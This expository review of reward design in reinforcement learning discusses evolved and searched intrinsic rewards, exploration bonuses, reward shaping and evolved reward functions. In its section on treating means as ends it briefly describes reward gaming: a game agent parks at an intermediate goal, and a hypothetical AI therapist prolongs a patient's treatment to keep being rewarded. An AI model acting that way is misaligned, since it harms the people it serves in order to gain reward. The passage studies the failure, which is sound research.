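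Singh and colleagues had set the closing probability at 0.1 to make running worthwhile. At that probability, an open box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the average walk between boxes. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, argued instead that waiting was the optimal policy. They calculated a 0.684 probability that a box would close before the agent could reach the other one. Their own distances and formula give about 0.57, which is still more than half.

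Neither calculation measures what matters, which is how many steps each meal takes. An agent that waits needs two steps to open the box and eat, then ten on average for the box to close, or 12 altogether. An agent that runs needs the walk plus two steps, and sometimes has to wait because the other box hasn't closed yet. If moves never fail, the totals are roughly these:

| Steps between the boxes | Number of layouts | Steps per meal if running | Steps per meal if waiting |
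|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| 15 | 1 | 17 | 12 |

Running is better in three of the six layouts and waiting in the other three. Averaged over all six, the two policies yield almost the same number of meals per step, and failed moves would make waiting the better policy. So running probably isn't why the best reward function did well. More likely, its agents learned to use the boxes sooner, as the step condition also indicates.

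### Can an optimal reward function do worse?

Singh and colleagues point out that an agent with the optimal reward function will never do worse than the same agent with the fitness-based one. This follows from the definition, because the optimal reward function is the highest-scoring member of R, and the fitness-based one is also in R. The experiments were needed to show that an agent can do *better* with the optimal one, and by how much.

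The guarantee covers only expected fitness, so an optimal reward function may do worse in some environments if it makes up for this in others. Dabney and Barto found something similar when they improved a reward function for the boxes world step by step instead of searching a list. Their reward function earned a total fitness of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the one from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple one based on fitness. With it, the agent learned very quickly in some layouts but failed to learn in others.

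The guarantee also applies only to the true optimum. A search over a list of numbers can miss a better reward function that lies between them. It also has to estimate each average from a limited number of lives, so the highest of 54,000 estimates is probably partly due to luck. If the luck is large enough, the winner could be worse than the fitness-based reward function. Singh and colleagues reported that their differences in fitness were significant at p < 0.00001, but even if all 54,000 reward functions were useless, there would be a nearly even chance that at least one would pass such a test. Dabney and Barto's rerun is better evidence for the boxes result, because they didn't choose the searched reward function by its score in their own runs.

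Singh and colleagues say that their arguments don't depend on finding the true optimum, only on some reward functions having an advantage over others. This is reasonable for a theory of where rewards come from, because evolution doesn't find true optima either. For an engineer, "optimal" describes the reward function the search is aiming for, which may not be the one it finds.

Changing the agent can matter as much as changing the environment. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in their version of the thirst world, in which life consisted of many 200-step episodes. They ranked the reward functions by the fitness of the resulting agents, then changed the discount rate γ or the step size and ranked them again. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and γ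 = 0.8, and 0.11 between two step sizes.

The best reward function at γ = 0.99 was a fitness-based one that gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for being sated, whether or not the agent was thirsty. In a smaller comparison of 107 reward functions written by people, the simplest one, which gave 1 for being sated and 0 otherwise, performed best with two of the four learning algorithms.

These results are evidence against treating the penalty of 0.04 as a fact about thirst, or even about this grid. They are consistent with the definition, which makes the optimal reward function depend on the agent. If anything, they suggest the dependence is stronger than the original experiments showed, because those experiments used one kind of learner and varied its settings only to find the best score. An engineer who searches for a reward function and then replaces the learning algorithm may have to search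 again.

Learning with a searched reward function can also fail in a new environment. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that it collapsed once the agent had a free action that reset its needs.

The search also takes a lot of computation. If each of the 54,000 reward functions needs 200 lives of 10,000 steps, the constant condition takes about 108 billion steps for each setting of α and ε. An agent with a fitness-based reward could learn a great deal in a small fraction of that time. The search therefore makes most sense when many agents will use the result, or when each agent has only a short life to learn in. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* suggests that such a search should help most when lifetimes are short, when environments vary, and when environments change during a life. The step condition combines all three.

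A standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advises designers to use reward to communicate what a robot should achieve, "not how you want it achieved". The thirst penalty and the reward for half-open boxes both break this rule, and they help. But Singh and colleagues still recommend the rule to people who write reward functions by hand, since agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without reaching the goal. Booth and colleagues' study supports this advice. When the food and water were as far apart as possible, only 47% of the participants' final reward functions had a best policy that solved the task. Most participants had considered how good each state was, but few had considered how the rewards would add up over time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used the same world to test whether extra information helps practitioners choose between reward functions.

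### Is the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic only one of degree?

Singh and colleagues concluded from these experiments that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness. The same search process produced rewards for eating and for opening boxes, in both cases because the rewards raised fitness. No feature of the resulting numbers marks one reward as extrinsic and the other as intrinsic. The two kinds lie on a continuum, with extrinsic rewards at the direct end and intrinsic rewards towards the other end.

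In animals, even the behaviors most directly related to evolutionary success only predict it. Singh and colleagues give the example of sex, which is more directly related to the survival of an animal's genes than childhood play is but isn't itself evolutionary success. They say all primary reward could therefore count as intrinsic in a strict sense.

This account is strongest in explaining why play can be rewarding in itself. An agent can find opening boxes rewarding without foreseeing that it will be useful or ever having found food in one, because opening boxes helped agents of its kind in other lives. This fits the evidence from infants and Harlow's monkeys, and it gives the reason for rewarding curiosity that the hand-written formulas lacked.

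The continuum itself is less secure, because nobody has said how to measure directness. One obvious measure is the number of steps between the rewarded event and the gain in fitness. In the 2009 experiments, Singh and colleagues called the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for boxes intrinsic, but this measure would reverse those labels. An agent in the constant condition can eat one step after opening a box, while an agent that has just drunk must walk at least five steps to the food. The labels seem to be based on Hull's familiar distinction between what is a bodily need, like thirst, and what isn't, like playing with boxes, rather than on distance from fitness.

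In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto and colleagues add that the complexity of the relationship matters as well as its directness. This may help in some cases, but it leaves two scales to combine, and neither has units.

The continuum also doesn't match how psychologists use the term "extrinsic". Their standard example of an extrinsic reward is payment, which is at least as far from reproduction as play is. Singh and colleagues could reply that money is a secondary reward and their continuum applies only to primary ones. That is a good reply, but it leaves out much of what psychologists call extrinsic motivation. Someone who solves a puzzle for a dollar and someone who solves it for fun have different goals, however far each goal is from reproduction.

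In a machine with a stated task, the ends of the continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward are usually easy to tell apart, although there is still no sharp boundary. In the thirst world, the fitness function counts being sated as success, but not drinking. The reward for drinking is therefore intrinsic by the definitions used here, despite the label it received in 2009.

Another objection is that it is not very surprising that the search found a reward for opening boxes, given what the experimenters had already chosen. They counted meals as fitness and built a world in which food came only from boxes. In the step condition, they withheld food for long enough that an agent with no interest in boxes would be unprepared. They also let reward depend on the state of the boxes, explicitly so that a reward function could encourage playing with them.

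The reward functions also left out location, which kept the search manageable but weakens the evidence for the division of labour between the two searches. The reward functions could not have stored where the water or the boxes were, even if that had raised fitness, so the agents had to learn it.

Despite this objection, the experiments show that intrinsic rewards can arise from selection for fitness. The lists also included the reward functions that made agents drink too much or neglect their food, and the experimenters did not pick the winners. In nature, no experimenter chooses the fitness function, since animals that leave more offspring become more common. But the experiments can't show how often such rewards would arise in worlds that weren't designed with them in mind.

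The title of the 2009 paper on the boxes experiment mentions an intrinsic reward for "exploration and manipulation", but the search found one only for manipulation. It could not have found a reward for novelty or surprise, because those depend on what the agent has observed before, and the reward depended only on what the agent observed at that moment.

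## Rewards that make up for an agent's limits: the foraging experiment

In a second experiment in their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the agent's past, so the search could find a reward for exploring. They also replaced the agent that learned values by trial and error with one that built a model of its world and used it to plan. This model relied on a false assumption.

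### Three corridors and a hidden worm

The world has nine cells in three rows. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the corridors connect only along the left side. The agent is a bird that eats worms, and there is one worm at the right end of one of the corridors. Eating the worm leaves the bird sated for one step. A new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

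The bird observes its position, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm in its cell. It can't see worms in other cells. Its past observations are useful, because if it has just looked in the middle corridor and found nothing, the worm must be somewhere else. But the bird's model can't use them, because it treats the current observation as a complete description of the world.

The model consists of counts. If the bird has taken action a in state s ten times and reached state s′ seven of those times, the model gives s′ a probability of 0.7. At every step the bird updates the counts, works out the best policy under the model, and takes that policy's first action. If several actions look equally good, it picks one at random.

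### Why a reward for eating leaves the bird stuck

The fitness-based reward function gives 1 when the bird is sated and 0 otherwise. Unlike in the boxes world, the exact numbers don't matter as long as being sated earns more, because the bird recomputes its values from the model at every step.

At first the bird wanders at random, because it has never earned a reward and its model predicts none. Suppose it eventually finds and eats a worm in the top corridor, the first time it enters the last cell. It has found a worm on its only step into that cell, so the model predicts that it always will. The bird leaves the cell and steps in again. The new worm is in another corridor, so the bird finds nothing, and the estimated probability falls to 1/2, then to 1/3 and 1/4 on later attempts.

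After 1,000 attempts, the estimated chance of finding a worm in this cell is still 1/1,000, and it never reaches zero. The bird has never seen a worm in the other two corridors, so under its model the chance of finding one there is zero. It therefore keeps stepping in and out of the same cell, although no worm will appear there until it has eaten the one elsewhere. Singh and colleagues describe the model as hallucinating food in places where the bird has found it before.

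They compared this bird with one that had no reward at all, for which every action ties and all movement is random, and with the best bird their search found. The figures are averages over 200 lives:

| Reward function | Weight on being sated | Weight on the exploration bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
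| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the fitness-based reward, a typical bird ate one worm by luck and never ate again. Planning made it do much worse than a bird that couldn't plan.

### A bonus that recovers

The reward functions in the search all had the form

r(s, a, h) = β₁φ₁(s) + β₂φ₂(s, a, h)

Here φ₁ is 1 if the bird is sated and 0 otherwise, h is the bird's history, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights in the table. The exploration bonus is

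φ₂(s, a, h) = 1 − 1/c(s, a, h)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. This is known as inverse recency. An action that the bird took in the same state one step ago earns no bonus. After two steps the bonus is 0.5, after ten it is 0.9 and after a hundred it is 0.99. A visit-count bonus only ever shrinks, but this one recovers when the bird leaves an action alone for a while. That suits a world in which the worm keeps moving and the bird has to explore all its life.

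After the bird has made a few trips into the empty end of the top corridor, the bonus for going there again is small, while the bonuses for actions in the other corridors have risen to nearly 1. The model still predicts a worm in the top corridor with some probability, but being sated adds only 0.147, so the bird moves on and searches the corridors fairly systematically. Without any reward for being sated, it would eat a worm only when it hadn't tried eating lately.

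The search was small because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so only their signs and their ratio matter. A gap as large as the one between 1.09 and 408.7 can't come from picking a reward function that scored well by chance, which was a concern with the 54,000 reward functions for the boxes. But the experimenters chose the bonus themselves, because they expected it to produce persistent exploration, and the search showed only that a large weight on it was worth having.

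The best bird still took about 24 steps per worm, while a bird that remembered which corridors it had already searched would need only about 8.7. The bonus probably causes part of the difference, because it rewards walking into a wall as much as entering a corridor, provided the bird hasn't done it recently.

### Separate rewards for the designer and the agent

Jonathan Sorg, who co-wrote the paper, developed the result into a general theory of design. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) points out that a reward function normally both expresses what the designer wants and guides the agent's behaviour. He separates these roles into two functions. The objective reward is the designer's measure of success, much like fitness, and the agent learns or plans with its own reward.

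He argues that the two should differ when the agent is bounded, meaning that its lifetime, memory, model or planning is too limited to find the best policy. The objective reward already leads an agent without such limits to the best possible behaviour, so the advantage of a separate reward should disappear as the limits do.

A bounded agent may collect more of the objective reward by pursuing a different reward that is easier for its planner. The bird can't plan a route to a worm that it can't see, but it can easily plan a route to a cell it hasn't visited lately. A different reward won't always help, because a planner that is bad at maximising one reward will often be bad at maximising another.

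To test whether the advantage disappears, Sorg made the worm visible and limited how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The bird had to plan eight steps ahead to find the reward for the farthest worm. If it planned only three steps ahead and the worm was farther away than that, it found no reward on any path, so it moved at random. Sorg searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9 and then measured performance over 200,000 steps.

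At depth 0 the bird moved at random whatever its reward, and from depth 8 on the objective reward was already optimal. In between, when the bird could plan ahead but not far, the exploration bonus helped a great deal. In some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of look-ahead.

In another test the limit was the length of the agent's life. The agent, a Q-learner, could eat worms worth 0.04 each to the designer or use them as bait for fish worth 1 each. To catch a fish, it had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which took about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and penalised eating fish. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but would have had too little time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best function rewarded fish and penalised worms. An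 agent with the objective reward switched to fish only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps.

Agents with different limits benefit from different rewards. In one world, the bird couldn't distinguish between the two cells of a dark room. Its model wrongly predicted that a bird entering from one side would sometimes come out on the other, so it kept going in and coming back out. The best reward function included a large penalty for actions whose results the model had recently predicted badly. With this reward function, the bird ate 9.0 worms per 100 steps, compared with 1.4 with the objective reward. The penalty is the opposite of the curiosity bonus for prediction error, and it helps because the bird's model can never learn to predict correctly what happens in the dark room.

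The weights from the dark room also worked in a world where a strong wind, which the model couldn't represent correctly, blocked the shortest route. The bird ate 7.8 worms per 100 steps with these weights, 8.1 with weights found by a search for that world, and 3.4 with the objective reward. So a reward that makes up for a weakness in the agent may still work in a new environment that exposes the same weakness. Two small grids are not much evidence for this, but it would explain why some intrinsic rewards seem useful almost everywhere.

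### Adjusting the reward within one life

Searching over whole lifetimes takes a lot of computation, and an engineer may have only one robot. Sorg therefore developed policy gradient for reward design, a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running. It requires an agent that plans with a model and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the agent is sated and inverse recency.

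Planning gives each available action a a score Q(a), the total reward that the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its plan. The agent chooses among the actions with probabilities

μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

where the sum covers every available action b. The larger τ is, the more reliably the agent takes the action with the highest score. Changing a weight in the reward function changes the scores, which changes the probabilities and, in the end, the amount of objective reward that the agent earns. The method estimates this effect and moves each weight in the direction that should increase the objective reward.

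At each step, the agent:

1. plans with its current weights, which gives the score Q(a) for each action and the gradient ∇Q(a), a list of how much the score would rise if each weight rose slightly;
2. chooses an action a and receives the objective reward r;
3. updates a running record, z ← ξz + τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)];
4. updates the weights, β ← β + αrz.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the gradient ∇Q(a) is the amount of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a, with later amounts counting for less. The bracket in step 3 compares this with the average over all the actions. ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old comparisons fade, and α sets the size of the changes to the weights. When the bird eats a worm, r is 1, and the weights rise on the features that the bird expected more of from its recent choices than from the alternatives. When r is 0, the weights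 stay the same.

Sorg proved that under certain technical conditions the weights converge, typically to values that no small change would noticeably improve. Much better weights may exist farther away. The extra computation is similar to the planning the agent already does, and it grows in proportion to the number of weights.

In a version of the foraging world with a visible worm and slightly unreliable movement, birds that planned fewer than seven steps ahead improved their rewards within 5,000 steps. Birds that planned seven steps ahead could foresee every worm, so they had nothing to gain. When Sorg gave the birds a false model with no walls between the corridors, they still learned good rewards eventually but took more than ten times as long, and birds that ignored the model learned fastest.

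### Why reward shaping can't free the bird

There was already a well-known way to add rewards without changing the task. It deals with a problem Randløv and Alstrøm met in 1998, when they gave a simulated cyclist a small reward for riding towards its goal. They gave no matching penalty for riding away, so the cyclist went in circles, collecting the reward each time it turned towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell published the solution in 1999. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

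F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs at least as much. Over H steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. As H grows, γᴴ shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the agent started but not on anything it did. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. (If a run can end, the final state needs a potential of zero.)

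In the robot's corridor, for example, let cell 3 have a potential of 3 and cell 4 a potential of 4, with γ = 0.9. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns a shaping reward of 0.6, and the step back earns −1.3. If the robot starts in cell 3 and goes back and forth forever, its discounted shaping rewards add up to −3. Every other endless route from cell 3 gives the same total, so the robot can't earn more shaping reward by going in circles.

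Because of this guarantee, potential-based shaping can't help the bird with the hidden worm. The potentials cancel along every sequence of states, however likely, so they also cancel in the bird's mistaken model. Repeatedly checking the same empty cell looked best in that model before shaping, so it still looks best afterwards. To help the bird, a reward has to change which policy looks best. The inverse-recency bonus does this because the bonus for an action depends on what the bird has been doing, and the bonuses don't cancel.

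Shaping can help agents with other limits. For a Q-learner, it has the same effect as raising or lowering the starting estimates, so it can speed up early learning, but the benefit wears off. It can also fully make up for a planner's short horizon, if that is the planner's only limit. When the horizon H is small, the term γᴴΦ(s_H) doesn't vanish, and it can stand in for the rewards beyond the horizon. If Φ is the value function of the best policy, one step of look-ahead is enough, but a designer who knows that function has already solved the problem.

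Sorg compared shaping with unrestricted rewards in the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions. The objective reward was 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The agents planned by sampling 100 continuations before each move, and the gradient method adjusted 64 weights, one for each square. In the unrestricted version, every position along a continuation earned a reward computed as a weighted sum based on who held each square. The shaping version used the same sum as the potential.

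When the agents looked 16 moves ahead, the unrestricted rewards did better than every form of shaping that Sorg tried. At two moves they had no advantage, and at 32 they were not reliably better than the best shaping. After training, the 16-move agent with unrestricted rewards averaged about 0.94 points per game against an opponent that looked two moves ahead. A two-move agent with a potential learned by playing both sides of the game averaged 0.88 against the same opponent. This comparison mixes the effect of the reward with that of looking farther ahead. The opponent was also weak, because it had only the objective reward and played at random until the end of the game was within two moves.

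### The economists' version of the argument

Economists have similarly asked why people care about food and sex for their own sake if evolution favours those who leave the most descendants. Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels (2006), in *Information, Evolution and Utility*, argued that it would be better to care only about descendants "if the agent fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world". People lack this understanding, so it helps to value some intermediate steps directly. This is close to Sorg's claim that only bounded agents benefit from a separate reward.

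Their argument also accounts for some apparently irrational fears. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. But people are not very good at telling snakes apart, and finding out by experiment can be fatal. A general fear of snakes makes up for poor information, as the penalty for prediction errors did in the dark room.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson also argue that evolution should set the strength of such preferences according to how ignorant people are of each outcome's importance, rather than in proportion to the outcome's effect on fitness, as one might expect. The foraging result is at least consistent with this. Only eating counts towards the bird's fitness, yet exploring, whose importance the model did not capture, received the larger weight. The comparison is loose, because the bird can earn the exploration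 bonus at every step and the reward for eating only occasionally.

### When a means becomes a trap

All these arguments favour rewarding means as well as ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how this can go badly wrong. In their terms, a terminal goal is something people value for itself, and an instrumental goal is something people value because it leads to a terminal goal. Their example has one state for each kind of goal and a third, the common state, where the agent spends most of its time.

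The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and moves to the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. From the terminal goal it returns to the common state. A good policy has the highest average reward per step over the long run.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/48, so that leaving the common state takes 48 steps on average. One round through all three states then takes 50 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5, one-twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal:

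| Policy | True reward per step | Mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 99/50 = 1.98 | 105/50 = 2.10 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that finds the best policy for the mistaken reward will stay at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst it could do under the true reward. The terminal goal still has by far the highest reward, but the agent can visit it only once every 50 steps, while it can collect the smaller reward at every step.

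The result depends on the long wait to leave the common state. If leaving took only 8 steps on average, a round would take 10 steps and earn 10.5 per step with the mistaken reward, so the agent would keep going round, as intended. In general, a reward of M/20 at the instrumental goal traps the agent only if ε is less than 1/19.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result about this world. A reward function conflates means and ends if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

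(1 − w)r + wV

where r is the true reward, V is the value function of the best policy, and w is a number above 0 and at most 1. The instrumental goal has a high value because it leads to the terminal goal, so even a small w makes it look rewarding. However small w is, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 1/48, a w of just over 3% is sufficient. With a wait of 8 steps, it would have to be about 15%. "Slight" conflation is therefore dangerous in some worlds and harmless in others. The worlds to worry about are those where the terminal goal is hard to revisit and a much easier state looks valuable because it leads there.

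Such mistakes can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may be thinking of their health, and common learning methods don't distinguish between these reasons. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from people. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder, a step towards finishing the level, and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist that is rewarded when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists handwashing for a minute. It might repeat this exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

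### Which result applies?

The two results are consistent because they concern different agents. The agent in the three-state example finds the exact best policy for whatever reward it has. By Sorg's own argument, such an agent can't gain from any reward other than the objective one and may lose a great deal. The bird, by contrast, had a model that made a reward for the end goal alone nearly useless.

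How the designer arrived at the reward also matters. Sorg, and Singh and colleagues, searched for rewards by measuring what the agents achieved, so a reward that kept agents pursuing a means without reaching the end would have scored badly. In the three-state example, nobody checks the reward against the outcome. Searching for a good reward requires an objective reward that the designer can measure, and Sorg explicitly assumes that designers know what they want. If the objective is a mistaken guess at what people value, searching for rewards that maximise it gives no protection against that mistake.

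The form of the reward matters too. The inverse-recency bonus falls when the bird repeats itself, so the bird earns less by staying in one place than by moving around. The reward of 5 in the three-state example does not fall, however long the agent stays. One participant in Booth and colleagues' study made the same kind of mistake with the reward for not being thirsty.

A reward that helps a limited agent may become harmful if the agent improves. Suppose an engineer gave the bird a memory of where it had already looked but kept the old weights. With a plain reward for eating, the bird would now find a worm every 8.7 steps on average. The old weights would still make it seek out neglected actions, including walking into walls, so it would probably eat less than it could. Shaping would avoid this risk. It also couldn't create the trap in the three-state world, because staying in one state would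 add nothing to the average reward. The same cancellation makes shaping useless to a bird with the wrong model.

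## Reward functions that evolve through births and deaths

In the thirst, boxes and foraging experiments, researchers scored each agent's life and kept the reward functions that produced the highest scores. Animals instead inherit their reward functions from their parents with small random changes, and a reward function spreads if the animals that have it leave more offspring. Simulations can copy this process.

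### Inherited likes and inherited habits

Ackley and Littman (1991) gave each of their simulated creatures two neural networks. The evaluation network produced a number for how good the creature's situation was, and the action network chose what to do. A creature inherited the weights of both. The action network changed with learning, but the evaluation network stayed fixed for life, so it worked as an inborn reward function.

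Evolution could therefore improve either a creature's inborn behavior or what it finds rewarding. For example, a creature could be born walking towards food, without needing a reward for food, or it could be born liking food and learn to walk towards it.

Populations that both learned and evolved were more successful than populations that did only one. This makes sense, because without selection nothing makes an evaluation network favour food over danger, and a creature may efficiently learn to do the wrong thing. Without learning, the whole behaviour has to arise by mutation. Ackley and Littman also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

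The advantage of combining learning and evolution may depend on the kind of learner. In 2026, *Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials. Some agents chose actions using lists of adjustable if-then rules instead of a neural network. Rule-based agents that learned but did not evolve survived about 74 steps longer, on average, than neural-network agents that did both.

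### A world without a score

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) removed the inherited habits. Every newborn starts with a random policy and inherits only a reward function and some energy from its parent.

The agents are discs with two motors in a walled rectangle where food appears at random places. An agent eats a piece of food by touching it with its front. At each step its energy e changes as follows:

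e ← e + (food eaten) − 0.00002·|a| − 0.001

Here |a| is the size of the motor output. One piece of food lasts an agent 1,000 steps at rest, or about 300 with both motors at full power.

Energy affects both death and birth. The chance of dying at each step is

κ/(1 + α·exp(βe)) + α′·exp(β′t)

where t is the agent's age and the other letters are positive constants. The first part falls as energy rises, and the second grows with age. The chance of having a child is

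0.0004/(1 + exp(−0.1e))

(The published formula lacks the minus sign, but Kanagawa and Doya describe a birth rate that rises with energy.) An agent with an energy of 20 has a child about every 2,800 steps if there is room nearby. It needs no mate, and it gives the child 40% of its energy, so it keeps 12 and the child starts with 8.

No part of the program ranks the agents. They learn from the reward

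r = w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × |a|

A child inherits its parent's weights w₁ and w₂, each with a random change that is usually a few hundredths but occasionally much larger. The weights stay between −10 and 10. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and started with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero.

In all five runs, the food weight was positive in nearly all of the last 5,000 agents and usually above 4, even though the program did not specify that food was good.

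The reward for movement was less predictable. Kanagawa and Doya expected it to become slightly negative, because moving uses energy. It did in three runs, but in the other two it became strongly positive. Even with a movement weight of 1, an agent at full power earns about 1.1 at every step, while a meal worth 4 comes about once in 1,000 steps. Nearly all the reward these agents collected was therefore for moving. They could still learn to find food, because moving at full power earns the same in every direction, so the reward for food can determine which way they go.

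Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the reward for movement helps newborns, which otherwise get little useful feedback before their first meal. The agents' short lives support this, since the average agent lived for 6,310 steps and updated its policy every 1,024 steps, or only about six times. The same reward may hinder an older agent that already knows how to forage, but the reward weights could not change during an agent's life.

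The reward for movement is intrinsic by the definition used here, since moving is not success and even uses energy. Selection can evidently produce such a reward without anyone scoring the agents, although it didn't do so reliably.

### When food is plentiful, moving or poisonous

Kanagawa and Doya then kept the food settings the same and changed the size of the world or the places where food appeared:

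| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Evolved reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 480 × 360 | 6,310 | 0.001 | Food strongly positive, movement mixed |
| Small, 360 × 360 | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Food slightly positive, movement unclear |
| Large, 480 × 480 | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Like the baseline, but movement slightly lower |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no change |
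| Food cluster that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Food positive, movement mostly negative |

They conclude that too much food can stop rewards from evolving, because agents survive regardless of what they find rewarding. This is plausible, but agents in the two easy worlds also lived much longer. Ten million steps is about 1,600 average lifetimes in the baseline world and only about 85 in the small world. The weights change only at birth, so they may have stayed near zero partly because fewer agents were born.

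The moving cluster jumped to the next corner after the agents had eaten 1,000 pieces of food. Kanagawa and Doya argue that the moves made learning more important and so favoured rewards that save energy. The movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, compared with three of the five baseline runs. This is weak evidence, because if the moving food made no difference, the two positive runs out of ten would still both fall in the baseline group 22% of the time.

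In two further experiments, the agents could distinguish a second kind of food and had a separate reward weight for it. In one, the second food was poor, giving 0.2 units of energy instead of 1. The weight for normal food again became strongly positive, but the weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that disliking poor food can help an agent concentrate on normal food. In the other experiment, the second food was poisonous and took away energy, yet its weight was positive in most runs.

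These mistakes may have survived because they lost the agents little energy. There could be three times as many pieces of normal food as of poor or poisonous food. By a rough calculation, an agent that ate everything it met would gain 3 units of energy from three normal pieces and lose 0.4 or 0.6 (the paper gives both figures) from one poisonous piece. Liking poison would waste at most a fifth of the energy it gained from normal food. Ignoring poor food would reduce its intake by only about 6%.

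Inheritance may also have preserved the mistakes. A child has only one parent, so it inherits all of that parent's weights together. If an agent with a taste for poison gets a mutation that makes it much keener on normal food, its descendants may take over the population and spread the taste for poison too. Because of this shared ancestry, the 5,000 agents at the end of a run are not independent evidence. Five runs is also a small sample.

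### Evolving the formula

Kanagawa and Doya fixed the formula for the reward and let only its weights evolve. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) evolved the formula itself. Niekum used genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs and makes altered copies of the ones that do best. Each program was a reward function for the thirst world. Niekum did use a fitness score, the same one as in the original search.

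With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward function beat the best one from the exhaustive search, because it could use numbers that weren't on the search's list. When Niekum added the agent's position as an input, progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final reward function was slightly better.

Because position was an input, the reward function could have stored locations, which the exhaustive search had ruled out. Rewarding the agent for going to one particular corner would often have misled it, but the food and water were always in *some* corner. The evolved function may have used this, though the published results don't establish it. When Niekum added two or four random-number inputs, progress slowed only a little, which suggests that the search learned to ignore them.

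### Extrinsic reward as a constraint

Real robots have also evolved rewards. Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, used three robots on wheels, each 22 cm long, in a 6 by 5 metre field with battery packs and four obstacles. The robots had fixed extrinsic rewards for avoiding collisions, capturing battery packs and "mating", which meant exchanging software genes by infrared. Their intrinsic rewards, which depended on what they saw, evolved.

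The robots did not add the two kinds of reward together. Their learning method solved a problem of this form:

maximise the average intrinsic reward, provided that each average extrinsic reward stays above its minimum

The robot maximises the intrinsic reward, and the extrinsic rewards only limit how it may do so. This could help the curious robot that runs its battery flat in a large building. With a weighted sum, enough new cells can outweigh any amount of missed charging, whereas a constraint lets the robot explore as much as it likes as long as it charges often enough.

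The robots spread their intrinsic rewards by mating. In an earlier version of the method, Uchibe and Doya (2007) let a robot mate once it satisfied some of the constraints, and then altered the rewards according to the robots' fitness. In the 2008 experiment, the robots evolved rewards for seeing battery packs and other robots, which encouraged them to approach both. All three robots learned to forage after about 130 minutes. Without the constraints, a robot maximising its intrinsic reward wandered around.

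Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya came closer to natural selection in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*. Several virtual agents took turns using each robot's body, and their reward functions evolved without the agents explicitly communicating their fitness.

Rewards written by hand can have odd results in such a world. In a simulation by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), the agents had no task except to survive, and they learned from a reward for energy. They lost interest in mating until the experimenters rewarded mating too.

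### What supplies the standard?

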